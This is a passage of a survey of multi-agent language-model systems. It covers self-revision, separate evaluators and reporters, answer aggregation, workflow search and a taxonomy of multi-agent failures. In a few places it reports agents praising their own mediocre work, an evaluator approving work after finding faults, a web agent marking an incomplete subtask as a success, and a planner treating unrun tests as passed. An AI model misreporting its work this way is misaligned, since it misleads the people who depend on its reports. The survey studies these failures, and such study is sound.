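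The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. It corrected 10.6% of all its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, which was more than a quarter of its right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points while abandoning about three quarters of its right answers, which looks more like guessing again than finding errors. Guessing again loses few right answers when almost every first answer is wrong. Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with a single first answer, though the revision took one or two extra calls. They did not test whether voting over the same number of calls would have done better.

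The other evidence from 2026 is also mixed:

- In Zhang's experiments, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 pairings of model and benchmark. On BoolQ, forceful instructions to change the answer did more harm than neutral ones.
- *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that a separate critique step improved revisions in most settings, especially for weaker models.
- *ReFlect* (2026) had two models with about 70 billion parameters stop every three steps of a ReAct loop to go through a checklist. They used more tokens, but their answers were no better.
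- Athrey, Pishehvar and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution*, added a critic that judged plans against five criteria. Its scores for choosing the right tools rose by less than one point on each of three benchmarks.

Zhang's results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because about half of the model's first attempts reached the limit of 1,024 thinking tokens before finishing.

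The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that almost every new system ties its critique to an outside signal, such as code execution results, retrieved documents or a solver's output, instead of relying on the critic's opinion alone. In *SAFE* (2026), for example, a separate verifier checks each reasoning step against the evidence supplied with the question.

### A planner, generator and evaluator at Anthropic

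*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to write complete applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on criteria that the finished feature must meet, and one sprint had 27 of them.

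Rajasekaran separated the generator and evaluator because Claude tended to praise its own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator was lenient at first too. It found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs to find errors of judgement and rewrote its prompt to correct them, and after several rounds the grades were reasonable. This was still much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

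The first test was a program for making video games, built with Claude Opus 4.5. A single agent's version looked right, but its game did not respond to the player. The full system produced a working game at more than 20 times the cost. Rajasekaran compared only one pair of runs and judged the results without outside raters. The planner had also enlarged the project to 16 features, so the comparison cannot show how much the evaluator added. It also did not include a single agent with the same budget for repeated attempts.

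When Opus 4.6 was released, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the work only after the generator finished the build. The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the new model could do reliably by itself, but it still helped with harder ones. In a four-hour run that cost $124, the system built a music production program, and the evaluator found that users could not move clips on the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. It was less useful for judging the music because Claude cannot hear.

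## The reporter: writing one answer from many findings

The reporter is the model call or piece of code that produces one answer for the user, however many agents work on the task. In a single reason-act loop, the model writes the answer in its last reply, with the whole history in its context. In a multi-agent workflow, the reporter usually sees only what the other agents pass on.

### What the reporter receives

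For short answers, the reporter may receive little information. In one of Tran and Kiela's systems, several workers solve a question in sequence, and the reporter receives the question and each worker's output without the reasoning behind it. The reporter is prompted to return only the final answer and not to solve the question itself. In another of their systems, the workers answer independently, and the reporter must pick the best answer, or the one closest to correct if all are wrong.

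Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, pass on much more. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes a system in which each subagent investigates one subtopic and writes up its findings with sources. The reporter receives all the findings and a brief stating what the user wants, then writes the report in one call.

*FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the findings in files instead. One agent browses the web, saves the pages it reads, and writes notes that cite a saved page for every statement. A second agent, which has no web access, writes the report. It opens whichever files it needs and can check the saved page if a note is unclear.

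Some reporters also write for other agents. In *STACKPLANNER* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the report agent either writes the final text or organises the findings so far into notes for later steps.

### Four ways to combine findings

| Method | How it works | Short answers | Long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Code joins the pieces in order | Useful only when the question asks for a list | Keeps every detail and citation, including repetitions and contradictions |
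| Majority vote | Code counts matching answers | Cheap, and effective when the samples disagree | Texts rarely match, so code must first group similar ones |
| Judge | A model picks one candidate | Can't do better than the best candidate | Loses anything found only in the other drafts |
| Synthesis | A model writes a new answer from all the candidates | Can overrule a wrong majority | Can combine several drafts, but can also drop or change their content |

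Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared voting, judging and synthesis in *Compute as Teacher*. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each answered every question eight times. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen 3 4B reached 81% with a majority vote and 85% when it wrote a new answer from all eight samples. Synthesis from one sample scored 80%, against 79% for the sample itself, so the extra model call alone does not explain the gain.

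The synthesised answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of the problems, and it was right in 86.3% of those cases. Synthesis therefore corrected about $0.048 \times 0.863$, or 4.1%, of the answers and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in at most 0.7% of cases, which fits the four-point gap. On about 1% of the problems, it was right although all eight samples were wrong, which neither a vote nor a judge can achieve.

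Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest of the three models, gained less from synthesis. Jayalath and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to identify and resolve differences between samples.

*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) also found that models did better by writing a new answer than by choosing among their samples. The gains tended to be larger when the best sample was much better than a single greedy answer. But *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a synthesis often copies one of its inputs, and reports that selection can work equally well. A judge is also easier to train, because a checker can mark all the candidates in advance, whereas each new synthesis needs its own check.

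A judge needs at least one good candidate answer. When agents shared 1,000 thinking tokens, Tran and Kiela's judge-based system averaged 33.3% across eight pairings of model and benchmark, while a system that synthesised the work of four specialised workers averaged 38.1%. With 10,000 tokens, the two scored 42.0% and 42.3%. The judge's candidates were probably poor at 1,000 tokens because each worker had only a fraction of the budget. However, the two systems also used different prompts and sampling settings for their workers, so the method of combining answers may not explain the gap.

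### Voting when answers have no fixed form

Universal self-consistency extends voting to open-ended text by having the model read all its samples and pick the one most consistent with the rest. *ModeX* (2026) instead groups the samples by similarity, without using a model as a judge, and reports gains on summarisation, code and mathematics.

In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) used a similar method to find out when such a vote helps. Their software groups samples by meaning with an embedding model and returns the most central answer in the largest group. They tested it with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and up to 64 samples per prompt.

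Voting raised accuracy on 50 maths problems by 10 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. On a set of 200 problems, one model gained 8.5 points. On open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice or explanations, the gain was at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, where differences below about 0.2 are noise.

The samples of open-ended text were too alike for a vote to matter. On a typical prompt, nearly all 64 answers fell into one group. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family had the same problem, but a model not yet trained to follow instructions gave varied answers. When Ahmed and Elafifi sampled with more randomness, quality fell by 0.64 points.

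Jayalath and colleagues nevertheless found that synthesis clearly beat every selection method on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations. The two results are compatible because HealthBench awards marks for individual points, such as advising the user to see a doctor, so two answers with the same overall meaning can get different marks. A synthesis can include the points from both answers, while a vote can only return one of them unchanged.

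### Right answers that go missing

Tran and Kiela looked for cases where a system found the right answer but failed to report it. They gave 1,175 questions, each requiring four linked facts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and searched its reasoning for the reference answer.

On 124 questions, the single agent was right and the sequential multi-agent system was wrong. In 23 of these, the right answer had appeared somewhere in the multi-agent system's reasoning. On 72 questions, only the multi-agent system was right, and the single agent had mentioned the right answer in 9 of them. Both systems therefore sometimes produced the right answer along the way but gave a wrong final answer, and the multi-agent system did so somewhat more often.

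Lost answers were also a small share of all failures. Both systems were wrong on another 714 questions, and the right answer appeared in their reasoning in only about 3% of those. In total, the multi-agent system lost about 42 answers in 838 failures, or 5%, and the single agent lost answers in about 4% of its failures. In most failures, the reasoning didn't contain the right answer, so a better reporter could not have recovered it.

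The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the search matched only exact wording. Even when both systems answered correctly, the search found the reference answer in the multi-agent system's reasoning only 64.5% of the time. But a model can also mention the right answer in passing without good grounds for it.

The analysis does not identify which step lost the answer. A worker may have considered the right answer but left it out of its output, so the reporter never received it. Or the output may have contained the answer and the reporter chose a different one. Changing the reporter's prompt would help only in the second case.

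Software can also extract the wrong part of a correct reply. For maths, Ahmed and Elafifi's software takes the answer the model put in a box or, if there is no box, the last number in the reply. If a reply without a box ends "so the total is 12, as in step 3", the software records a vote for 3.

A reporter can also drop contradictions between findings. Suppose one agent reports that company B filed on 1 March and another reports 14 March, because it found the corrected version. A reporter whose prompt allows only a final answer has to choose a date, and the user never learns that the sources disagreed. Concatenation leaves both dates in the text, and a vote returns the more common one. A synthesis can explain the difference, but only if its prompt allows it and the notes include enough detail.

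### Keeping claims attached to their sources

DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks in 22 fields, has a separate test for citations. A model extracts each claim in the report that has a link and then judges whether the linked page supports it. Zhu and colleagues report these results, where quality is a model's score for the report relative to a reference report, and 50 means equally good:

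| System | Quality | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's system, GPT-5 | 50.60 | 34.7% |
| FS-Researcher, GPT-5 | 52.76 | 60.0% |
| FS-Researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.94 | 76.2% |
| FS-Researcher, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.51 | 78.2% |

With GPT-5, LangChain's system and FS-Researcher were close in quality but differed widely in citation accuracy. Part of the gap may be because LangChain's subagents condense their findings before the reporter sees them, while FS-Researcher's notes link each statement to a saved page. The model also affects citation accuracy. GPT-5 tended to put several citations at the end of a paragraph, so the checker could not always match each one to the right claim.

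Some systems add citations in a separate step so that the writer can concentrate on the text. In Anthropic's research system, as described in ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, a citation agent receives the finished report and the source documents and works out where each citation belongs. This agent must also be able to reject claims that the sources don't support. If the writer has changed a figure and the agent just cites the closest page, the wrong number will appear to have a credible source.

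Ordinary code can manage the reference list. *TVIR* (2026) describes a system that removes uncited sources, merges duplicates and renumbers the rest. *SearchArt* (2026) describes code that builds the list from stored records of the evidence, which rules out invented references. Neither step checks whether a cited page supports the claim next to it. A scaffold could also run a check like the benchmark's before the report goes out and send unsupported claims back to the writer.

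### One writer or several

LangChain's early research agent had subagents write the sections of a report in parallel. LangChain found that this was fast, but the sections did not fit together because the writers had not coordinated. It kept the parallel research and gave all the writing to one model call. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) also uses one writer with access to all the research, and argues that parallel systems leave each agent without some of what the others know.

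Coding agents face a stricter form of the same problem because two sets of changes that each work alone can break a program when combined. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has settled on a similar rule, according to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026). One agent does all the writing, and others review code or give advice.

LangChain gives no measurements for its change, and the best published comparison points the other way. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which each agent researches one section and writes it from its own findings, so it never has to condense its evidence for another writer. Code joins the sections. A global editor then reads the whole draft and decides what to change, and local editors revise the individual sections. The team removed parts of the system and measured how well the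 reports met two benchmarks' lists of criteria:

| Version | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.68 | 79.14 |
| One agent researches and writes everything | 45.64 | 78.49 |
| No editors | 48.60 | 78.00 |

Several writers beat a single agent by 3.0 points on one benchmark and 0.7 on the other. The single agent had the same plan but also did all the research in one history, so its lower scores could come from the crowded context during research, which LangChain's design also avoids. The team did not test one writer working from the findings of parallel researchers. It ran these tests on benchmark subsets it had already used during development.

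Zhu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the writing step. Their reporter drafts an outline, then writes one section per session and checks it against a list before moving on. When it wrote the whole report at once from the same notes, the quality score fell from 52.76 to 47.63, and the text tended to read like a list of facts. A single agent that did both the browsing and the writing scored 42.41.

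These gaps are less certain than they look. Writing by section used many more model calls, with no limit on the number of sessions. Zhu and colleagues also say they ran these experiments on ten sampled tasks, but the full system's score is identical to its score on all 100, so the versions may not have been tested on the same tasks.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a long report benefits from being written in parts, but they don't show that the parts need different writers. To test that, an experiment would have to give the same notes to one writer who works through the sections in order and to several who write them at the same time.

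The scores may also fail to reflect repetition, the main weakness of parallel writing. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) finds that a model judging a complete report often overlooks repeated content. Its method has the judge compare every pair of paragraphs and rate each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no repetition. A report with 60 paragraphs has 1,770 pairs, so this thorough check takes a lot of computation.

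Designers have tried to prevent repetition at different stages. *CogGen* (2026) compares the plans for all the sections and removes overlaps before any writing starts. *TVIR* writes the sections in order, giving the writer a summary of the earlier ones, which takes longer than writing them all at once.

The LongCat system deals with repetition between sections after the draft is written. In a report on investment theory, two sections described the same 1992 finding about share returns, so the global editor kept the details in one and had the other refer to it. The final text still contained the reference "S1.5", although the section's heading no longer showed that number.

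Editing added little to the overall scores. In a separate test by the LongCat team, one round with an improved editor lowered the DeepResearchBench II score from 55.87 to 55.15, while three rounds raised it to 58.38. On ResearchRubrics, three rounds left the score almost unchanged. An automatic judge found the text slightly easier to read after three rounds, with a preference score of 53.96, where 50 means no preference. Every editor reads the full draft in every round, so the total amount of text the editors read grows with the number of sections and the length of the report.

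## Connecting the roles into a workflow

A multi-agent system also needs rules for which role reads which message, which role acts next and when the job is done. These rules largely determine how many model calls the system makes.

### Ways of wiring agents

Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four ways of connecting several agents. Another common design is a fixed pipeline, which Yu and colleagues call a chain. In the table, $n$ is the number of agents, $k$ is the maximum number of steps an agent takes per round, $r$ is the number of rounds, and $p$ is the number of extra rounds in which workers message each other.

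| Wiring | Who sees what | Who decides when to stop | Model calls, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent sees the whole history | The agent | $k$ |
| Fixed pipeline | Each role sees the message from the role before it | The code, after the last role | about $nk$ |
| Independent workers | Each worker sees only the task, and a merger sees every result | Each worker, for its own part | $nk + 1$ |
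| Orchestrator with workers | Workers see their instructions, and the orchestrator sees every report | The orchestrator | $rnk + r$ |
| Peer discussion | Every agent reads the others' messages | Agreement, or a limit on rounds | $rnk + 1$ |
| Mixture | As with an orchestrator, plus some messages between workers | The orchestrator | $rnk + r + p$ |

With four agents, ten steps and three rounds, one agent makes at most 10 calls, a pipeline 40, independent workers 41, a discussion 121 and an orchestrated team 123. Independent workers make about as many calls as a pipeline but finish sooner. They run at the same time and take about as long as one agent, while each role in a pipeline waits for the one before it.

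These counts are upper limits. A planner usually needs one call, not ten, and Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer steps than the single agent so that the totals matched. The counts also don't account for the length of each call. In a discussion, each agent writes one message per round but reads $n-1$ messages, so the total reading grows with the square of the number of agents. Kim and colleagues measured overheads of 58% for independent workers and 515% for the mixture, relative to one agent.

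Systems that connect their agents in the same way can still differ. Kim and colleagues merged the outputs of independent workers only by joining them, which could not catch an error, while a different merger might take a vote. An orchestrator may or may not be able to overrule a worker, and workers may keep their histories between rounds or start afresh. Yu and colleagues also list routing, in which the system sends each task to one specialist based on the type of task.

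### One question through five roles

In the filing-date example, company A filed on 14 February and company B on 1 March, with a corrected version on 14 March. A pipeline in which the critic can send work back to the tool-caller might handle the question like this:

| Role | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The question and the tool descriptions | Find A's filing date, find B's, compare them |
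| Tool-caller | The two search steps | A: 14 February. B: 14 March |
| Reasoner | The question and the two dates | A filed first |
| Critic | The question, the dates, the conclusion and the raw search results | B's 14 March filing is a correction, so find the original |
| Tool-caller | The critic's message and its own history | B: 1 March |
| Reasoner | The new date | A filed first, on 14 February, and B on 1 March |
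| Critic | The new dates and conclusion | Approved |
| Reporter | The question and the approved conclusion | Company A filed first, on 14 February. Company B filed on 1 March |

This takes nine model calls, because the tool-caller needs one call to request both searches and another to write up the results. A single reason-act loop could do the task in two. The critic catches the mistake only because the scaffold shows it the raw results. The conclusion that A filed first was correct, so a critic that saw only the conclusion would have approved it, and the user could have received the wrong date for B.

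### OctoTools

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OctoTools*, describe a published system close to this pipeline. It works as follows:

1. The planner reads the question and a "tool card" for each tool, which lists its inputs, outputs, example commands and known weaknesses. It then writes a general plan.
2. For each step, the planner picks a subgoal, a tool and the relevant context.
3. A separate model call turns that choice into a short Python script. Ordinary code runs the script and adds the result to the trajectory.
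4. A verifier judges whether the results so far are enough to answer the question. If not, the planner chooses another step.
5. A summariser writes the answer from the trajectory.

In place of a separate reasoner, OctoTools has a tool that calls the base model, for example to solve a maths problem in writing. The table gives average accuracy on 16 benchmarks with GPT-4o. AutoGen, LangChain and GPT-Functions are other ways of running a model with tools. Each had the same tools as OctoTools and a limit of ten steps and 300 seconds.

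| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 49.2% |
| Chain of thought | 50.8% |
| AutoGen | 47.9% |
| GPT-Functions | 51.0% |
| LangChain | 51.2% |
| OctoTools with the base model as its only tool | 53.4% |
| OctoTools with tools selected for each benchmark | 58.5% |

AutoGen did worse than a direct answer, probably because it seldom used the specialised tools. Those tools accounted for 67.8% of OctoTools' tool use, but only about 11% of AutoGen's and LangChain's. On PathCLS, a test of classifying pathology images, the toolbox included a specialised classifier. All four tool-using systems scored between 56% and 59%, against 36.0% for a direct answer, so the classifier improved accuracy and the choice of workflow made little difference.

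Lu and colleagues chose OctoTools' tools for each benchmark using 100 validation examples, which added 1.5 points over enabling all of them. They did not test the system without its planner or its verifier, so how much each contributes is unknown. The verifier seems to save steps, since runs with GPT-4o averaged 2.56 steps out of a possible ten.

### From CAMEL to Magentic-One

Five systems from 2023 and 2024 made these designs popular. CAMEL, from March 2023, had two copies of GPT-3.5 talk to each other, one as a user giving instructions and the other as an assistant carrying them out. Human judges preferred CAMEL's solution over a single reply from GPT-3.5 about three quarters of the time. However, GPT-4, a stronger model, had condensed each conversation into the solution that the judges read.

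ChatDev, from July 2023, linked such two-agent conversations into a chain that followed the phases of a software project: design, coding and testing. MetaGPT, from August 2023, gave agents job titles such as product manager, architect and engineer. Instead of chatting, the agents exchanged structured documents through a shared pool from which each role took what it needed. MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, against 67% for a single GPT-4 reply, but MetaGPT could also run its code and fix errors. The ChatDev and MetaGPT papers each compared the two systems and reported that their own did better, so the choice of tasks and scoring probably mattered as much as how the agents were connected.

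AutoGen, a toolkit that Microsoft researchers released in August 2023, lets a developer define agents that can message each other, run code or ask a person for input, and then program their conversation. On the MATH benchmark, a pair of AutoGen agents scored 69.5% against 55.2% for GPT-4 alone, but again only the agents could run code.

Magentic-One, a Microsoft system from November 2024, uses an orchestrator to direct four specialist agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. The orchestrator keeps one written record of facts and plans and another of progress, and it revises the plan when progress stalls. The evaluation compared Magentic-One with published leaderboard scores from systems that had other models and budgets. It solved 38% of the tasks in the GAIA benchmark, roughly level with the best systems of the time. None of the five evaluations relied on a comparison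 with a single agent that had the same tools and compute.

### A workflow drawn in advance or during the run

Programmers fixed the order of work in ChatDev and MetaGPT, while in Magentic-One the model decides it during the task. *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, using the same worker roles and models for both. The programmed workflow was OWL, an open-source system that splits a task into subtasks and starts over with a new split when one fails.

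With Grok 4.1 Fast in every role, each system solved 106 tasks. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini replaced it in the worker roles, the system with the orchestrator solved 105 and OWL solved 91. In one OWL failure, the web agent found all the winners of the television show *Survivor* but not all their birth dates, and marked the subtask as successful. OWL's rules allowed only success or failure, so the later steps used an incomplete list. An orchestrator can read the agent's report and ask for the missing dates.

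The fourteen-task gap is moderate given that each task was attempted only once, and several members of the team work for Coral Protocol, which makes the messaging toolkit their system uses. Still, weak workers plausibly do more harm in a fixed workflow, because they return more partial results that its programmer did not foresee.

### Searching for a workflow

A search procedure can also design the workflow. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write new agents as Python code and used the cheaper GPT-3.5 to run them. The search began with an archive of known designs, such as self-consistency and Self-Refine. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-4 read the archive, described a new design, wrote its code and revised it twice. The system then tested the agent on validation questions and added it to the archive with its score. *AutoFlow* and other systems use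 the same basic loop of sampling, evaluating and repeating, according to *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025).

The best agent found scored 53.4% on maths problems in several languages, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. On multi-subject and science questions, the gains were three to four points, about equal to the margin of error.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, organised the search as a tree. Each node is a complete workflow, whereas in LATS a node is a partial attempt at one task. To choose which workflow to modify next, AFlow gives workflow $i$, with validation score $s_i$, the probability

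$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of candidate workflows, $s_{\max}$ is the highest score, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. A fifth of the probability is therefore spread evenly over the candidates, which always include the blank starting workflow, and the rest favours high scorers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then makes one change, such as adding a voting step or rewording a prompt. AFlow runs the result five times on validation questions and records whether the change helped.

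With GPT-4o-mini running the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3% across six benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for answering directly and 76.0% for self-consistency with five samples. The 5.7% gain reported in the paper is relative to self-consistency, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. ADAS averaged 67.2% on the same benchmarks, lower than answering directly, but it was run by the team behind AFlow, a competing method.

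AFlow's lead over the best hand-designed method was largest on MBPP (83.4% against 73.6%), where its building blocks could run code and the hand-designed methods could not. On GSM8K, twenty rounds of search produced a workflow that scored 0.8 points higher than answering directly. During that search, adding a review step that rewrote answers without any reasoning lowered accuracy.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one AFlow search. *WirelessAgent++* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search for wireless-network tasks that cost under $5 per task. That search often replaced a reason-act loop with ordinary code once it had found a sequence of tool calls that worked.

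### One search, step by step

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, to search for scaffolds. The code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold are saved in folders, and the agent reads what it needs. In one search on Terminal-Bench 2, it read a median of 82 files per round. That search started from Terminus-KIRA, a scaffold that people had built for this benchmark, which scored 64.4% in the search.

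- In rounds 1 and 2, the agent fixed what looked like bugs and also rewrote the prompt to include instructions about cleaning up. The scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%.
- In round 3, it noticed that both failures shared the new prompt and concluded that the instructions made the model delete files it still needed. With the old prompt and two of the fixes, the score was 63.3%.
- In rounds 4 to 6, it changed how the model confirms that it has finished, softened the cleanup instructions and tried to remove idle turns. All three versions scored below the starting point.
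- In round 7, it left the loop alone. Before the first model call, the new scaffold ran one command that listed the working folder, the installed programming languages and the available memory, and added the output to the prompt. This was the best version of the run.

The reported scores are all multiples of 1/90, so they may come from 90 trials on a subset of the tasks. That would explain why Terminus-KIRA scored 64.4% here but 74.7% on the full benchmark. It would also mean that round 3 fell short by one trial.

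On the full benchmark, the new scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, 1.7 points higher than Terminus-KIRA. With Claude Haiku 4.5 it scored 37.6%, 3.9 points higher. It did better on seven of the 89 tasks, most of which needed specialised software that might not have been installed. Lee and colleagues searched for the scaffold and scored it on the same 89 tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

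Reading the full logs seems to help the agent find better scaffolds. In a separate search on text classification, the typical candidate scaffold reached 50.0% when the agent could read the logs, 34.9% when it received scores and summaries, and 34.6% when it received only scores.

A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky candidates. AFlow reduces this problem by running each workflow five times. *WHALE* (2026), which combines the Meta-Harness search with training the model's weights, tries each example only once per scaffold. *HERO* (2026), in its rerun of Meta-Harness, keeps the original scaffold unless a candidate scores higher, but a lucky candidate can still do so.

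### Do the gains carry over to other models?

Hu and colleagues took the three best agents they had found with GPT-3.5 and ran them on other models. They used the ARC benchmark, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid pattern into another. Two of the three agents appear below, with Self-Refine for comparison.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
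| Best with GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 38.7% |
| Third best with GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 9.7% | 37.0% | 48.3% |
| Self-Refine | 6.7% | 6.3% | 23.0% | 39.3% |

The agent that scored highest with GPT-3.5 did no better than Self-Refine on the two Claude models, while the agent that ranked third with GPT-3.5 scored highest on all three new models. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging its own answers and needed an elaborate feedback system, while the stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision.

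AFlow's workflows also suited some models better than others. On HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% with the workflow found for it and 90.8% with the one found for DeepSeek-V2.5, slightly below self-consistency at 91.6%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with either workflow than with any hand-designed method. The test set had about 131 problems, so the 3.9-point gap amounts to about five problems, and most of the other gaps amount to one or two.

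For olympiad-level maths, Lee and colleagues searched for a method of retrieving useful examples from more than 500,000 solved problems and chose the best one using GPT-OSS-20B. That method raised the accuracy of all four models not used in the search, by 1.6 to 8.7 points, and the average gain across all five models was 4.7 points. The search added little, though, because retrieving the five most similar problems with an embedding model gained 4.0 points.

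A workflow found for one model can help another, but the best workflow often differs between models. Developers who switch models would benefit from retesting several of the top candidates, including the plain loop.

### Shared and separate histories

The workflow also determines whether agents share a history or keep separate ones. A shared history lets every role check what the others did, but the model has to process all of it on each call.

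*MadAgents* (Plehn, Schiller and Schmal, 2026) combines shared and separate histories in a system that helps physicists simulate particle collisions. The orchestrator, the planner and the reviewer (the critic) share one conversation. Each worker sees only its instructions from the orchestrator and its own work, and reports back when it finishes. In one task, a worker reported that it had installed the simulation program but that the program would not start because the Python module six was missing. The next worker installed the module. Separate histories worked here because the report included the failed start as well as the installation.

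The shared conversation contains the agents' replies but not their reasoning. When the scaffold included earlier reasoning (probably the orchestrator's own, though the description is not entirely clear), the orchestrator kept calling the same agent with almost identical instructions. Without that reasoning, the orchestrator lost its short-term plans, so the developers gave it a field for brief notes about its next steps.

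A later version gives every agent its own conversation, because developers usually train language models on conversations with a single assistant. The scaffold copies the exchange between the user and the orchestrator into the planner's and reviewers' prompts, and can add the relevant step of the plan to a worker's instructions. The orchestrator now keeps its reasoning between tool calls. This suggests the repeated calls came from mixing several roles in one conversation rather than from the reasoning itself, but Plehn and colleagues give no measurements comparing the two versions.

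## How errors arise and spread between agents

An agent that receives a message from another agent usually can't see the work behind it. If the message is wrong or incomplete, the receiver builds on it, and the mistake can reach the final answer even if every later step is sensible.

### The failures in 1,642 trajectories

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 trajectories from seven open-source systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, Magentic-One, AG2 (formerly AutoGen), HyperAgent, OpenManus and a system built on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps. The tasks covered programming, maths and general assistance. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across the systems, but each system was tested on its own benchmark, so the rates don't show which systems are more reliable.

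Six experts first read about 150 trajectories, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and grouped the problems they found without predefined categories. Three annotators then independently labelled five trajectories at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Over three rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is based on at most 15 trajectories. OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the rest, and its kappa against the human labels was 0.77.

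The resulting scheme, called MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Breaking the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting differently from the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
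| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the labels, and one trajectory can have several.

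Many of these failures can occur without a second agent. A single ReAct agent also repeats steps and can act against its own reasoning. The four modes that most clearly involve a partner (not asking, restarting, ignoring and withholding) make up only about 12% of the labels, though withholding may be undercounted because an annotator has to notice something missing from a message. Cemri and colleagues did not run a single agent on the same tasks, so their data can't show that dividing the work caused the failures. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 supplied more than four fifths of the trajectories, so the overall shares mostly reflect those three systems.

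### How a mistake gets through

Agents can leave out constraints or findings when they hand work to each other. In one AppWorld run, the agent responsible for the phone app had the required username format but did not send it to the supervisor. The supervisor did not request it and kept trying to log in with a username in the wrong format. In a HyperAgent run, the Navigator agent found a fix for a bug but sent the Planner the relevant code without the fix, and the Planner started looking for one itself. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams whose separate planning, execution and review agents lost context at each handoff and used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

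Two agents can also make incompatible assumptions. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, gives an example in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). If one agent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another draws the bird, both can follow their instructions and still produce a background that looks like Super Mario and a bird that looks like it comes from another game.

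An agent that stops too early passes on unfinished work. ChatDev's "chief product officer" sometimes ended its discussion with the "chief executive" before they had dealt with all the user's constraints, and the programmers then worked from an incomplete specification. Agents can also prolong a conversation that should end. An AG2 agent correctly replied that a maths problem lacked the necessary information, but its partner kept telling it to continue.

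A checker may approve something it never tested. ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program that compiled but broke the rules of chess. In a HyperAgent run, the agent responsible for running tests said its output was only an example, but the Planner treated the tests as run and passed.

Agents usually duplicate work because their instructions are vague. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that Anthropic's subagents repeated each other's searches or left gaps unless the orchestrator gave each one an objective, boundaries, an output format and guidance on tools.

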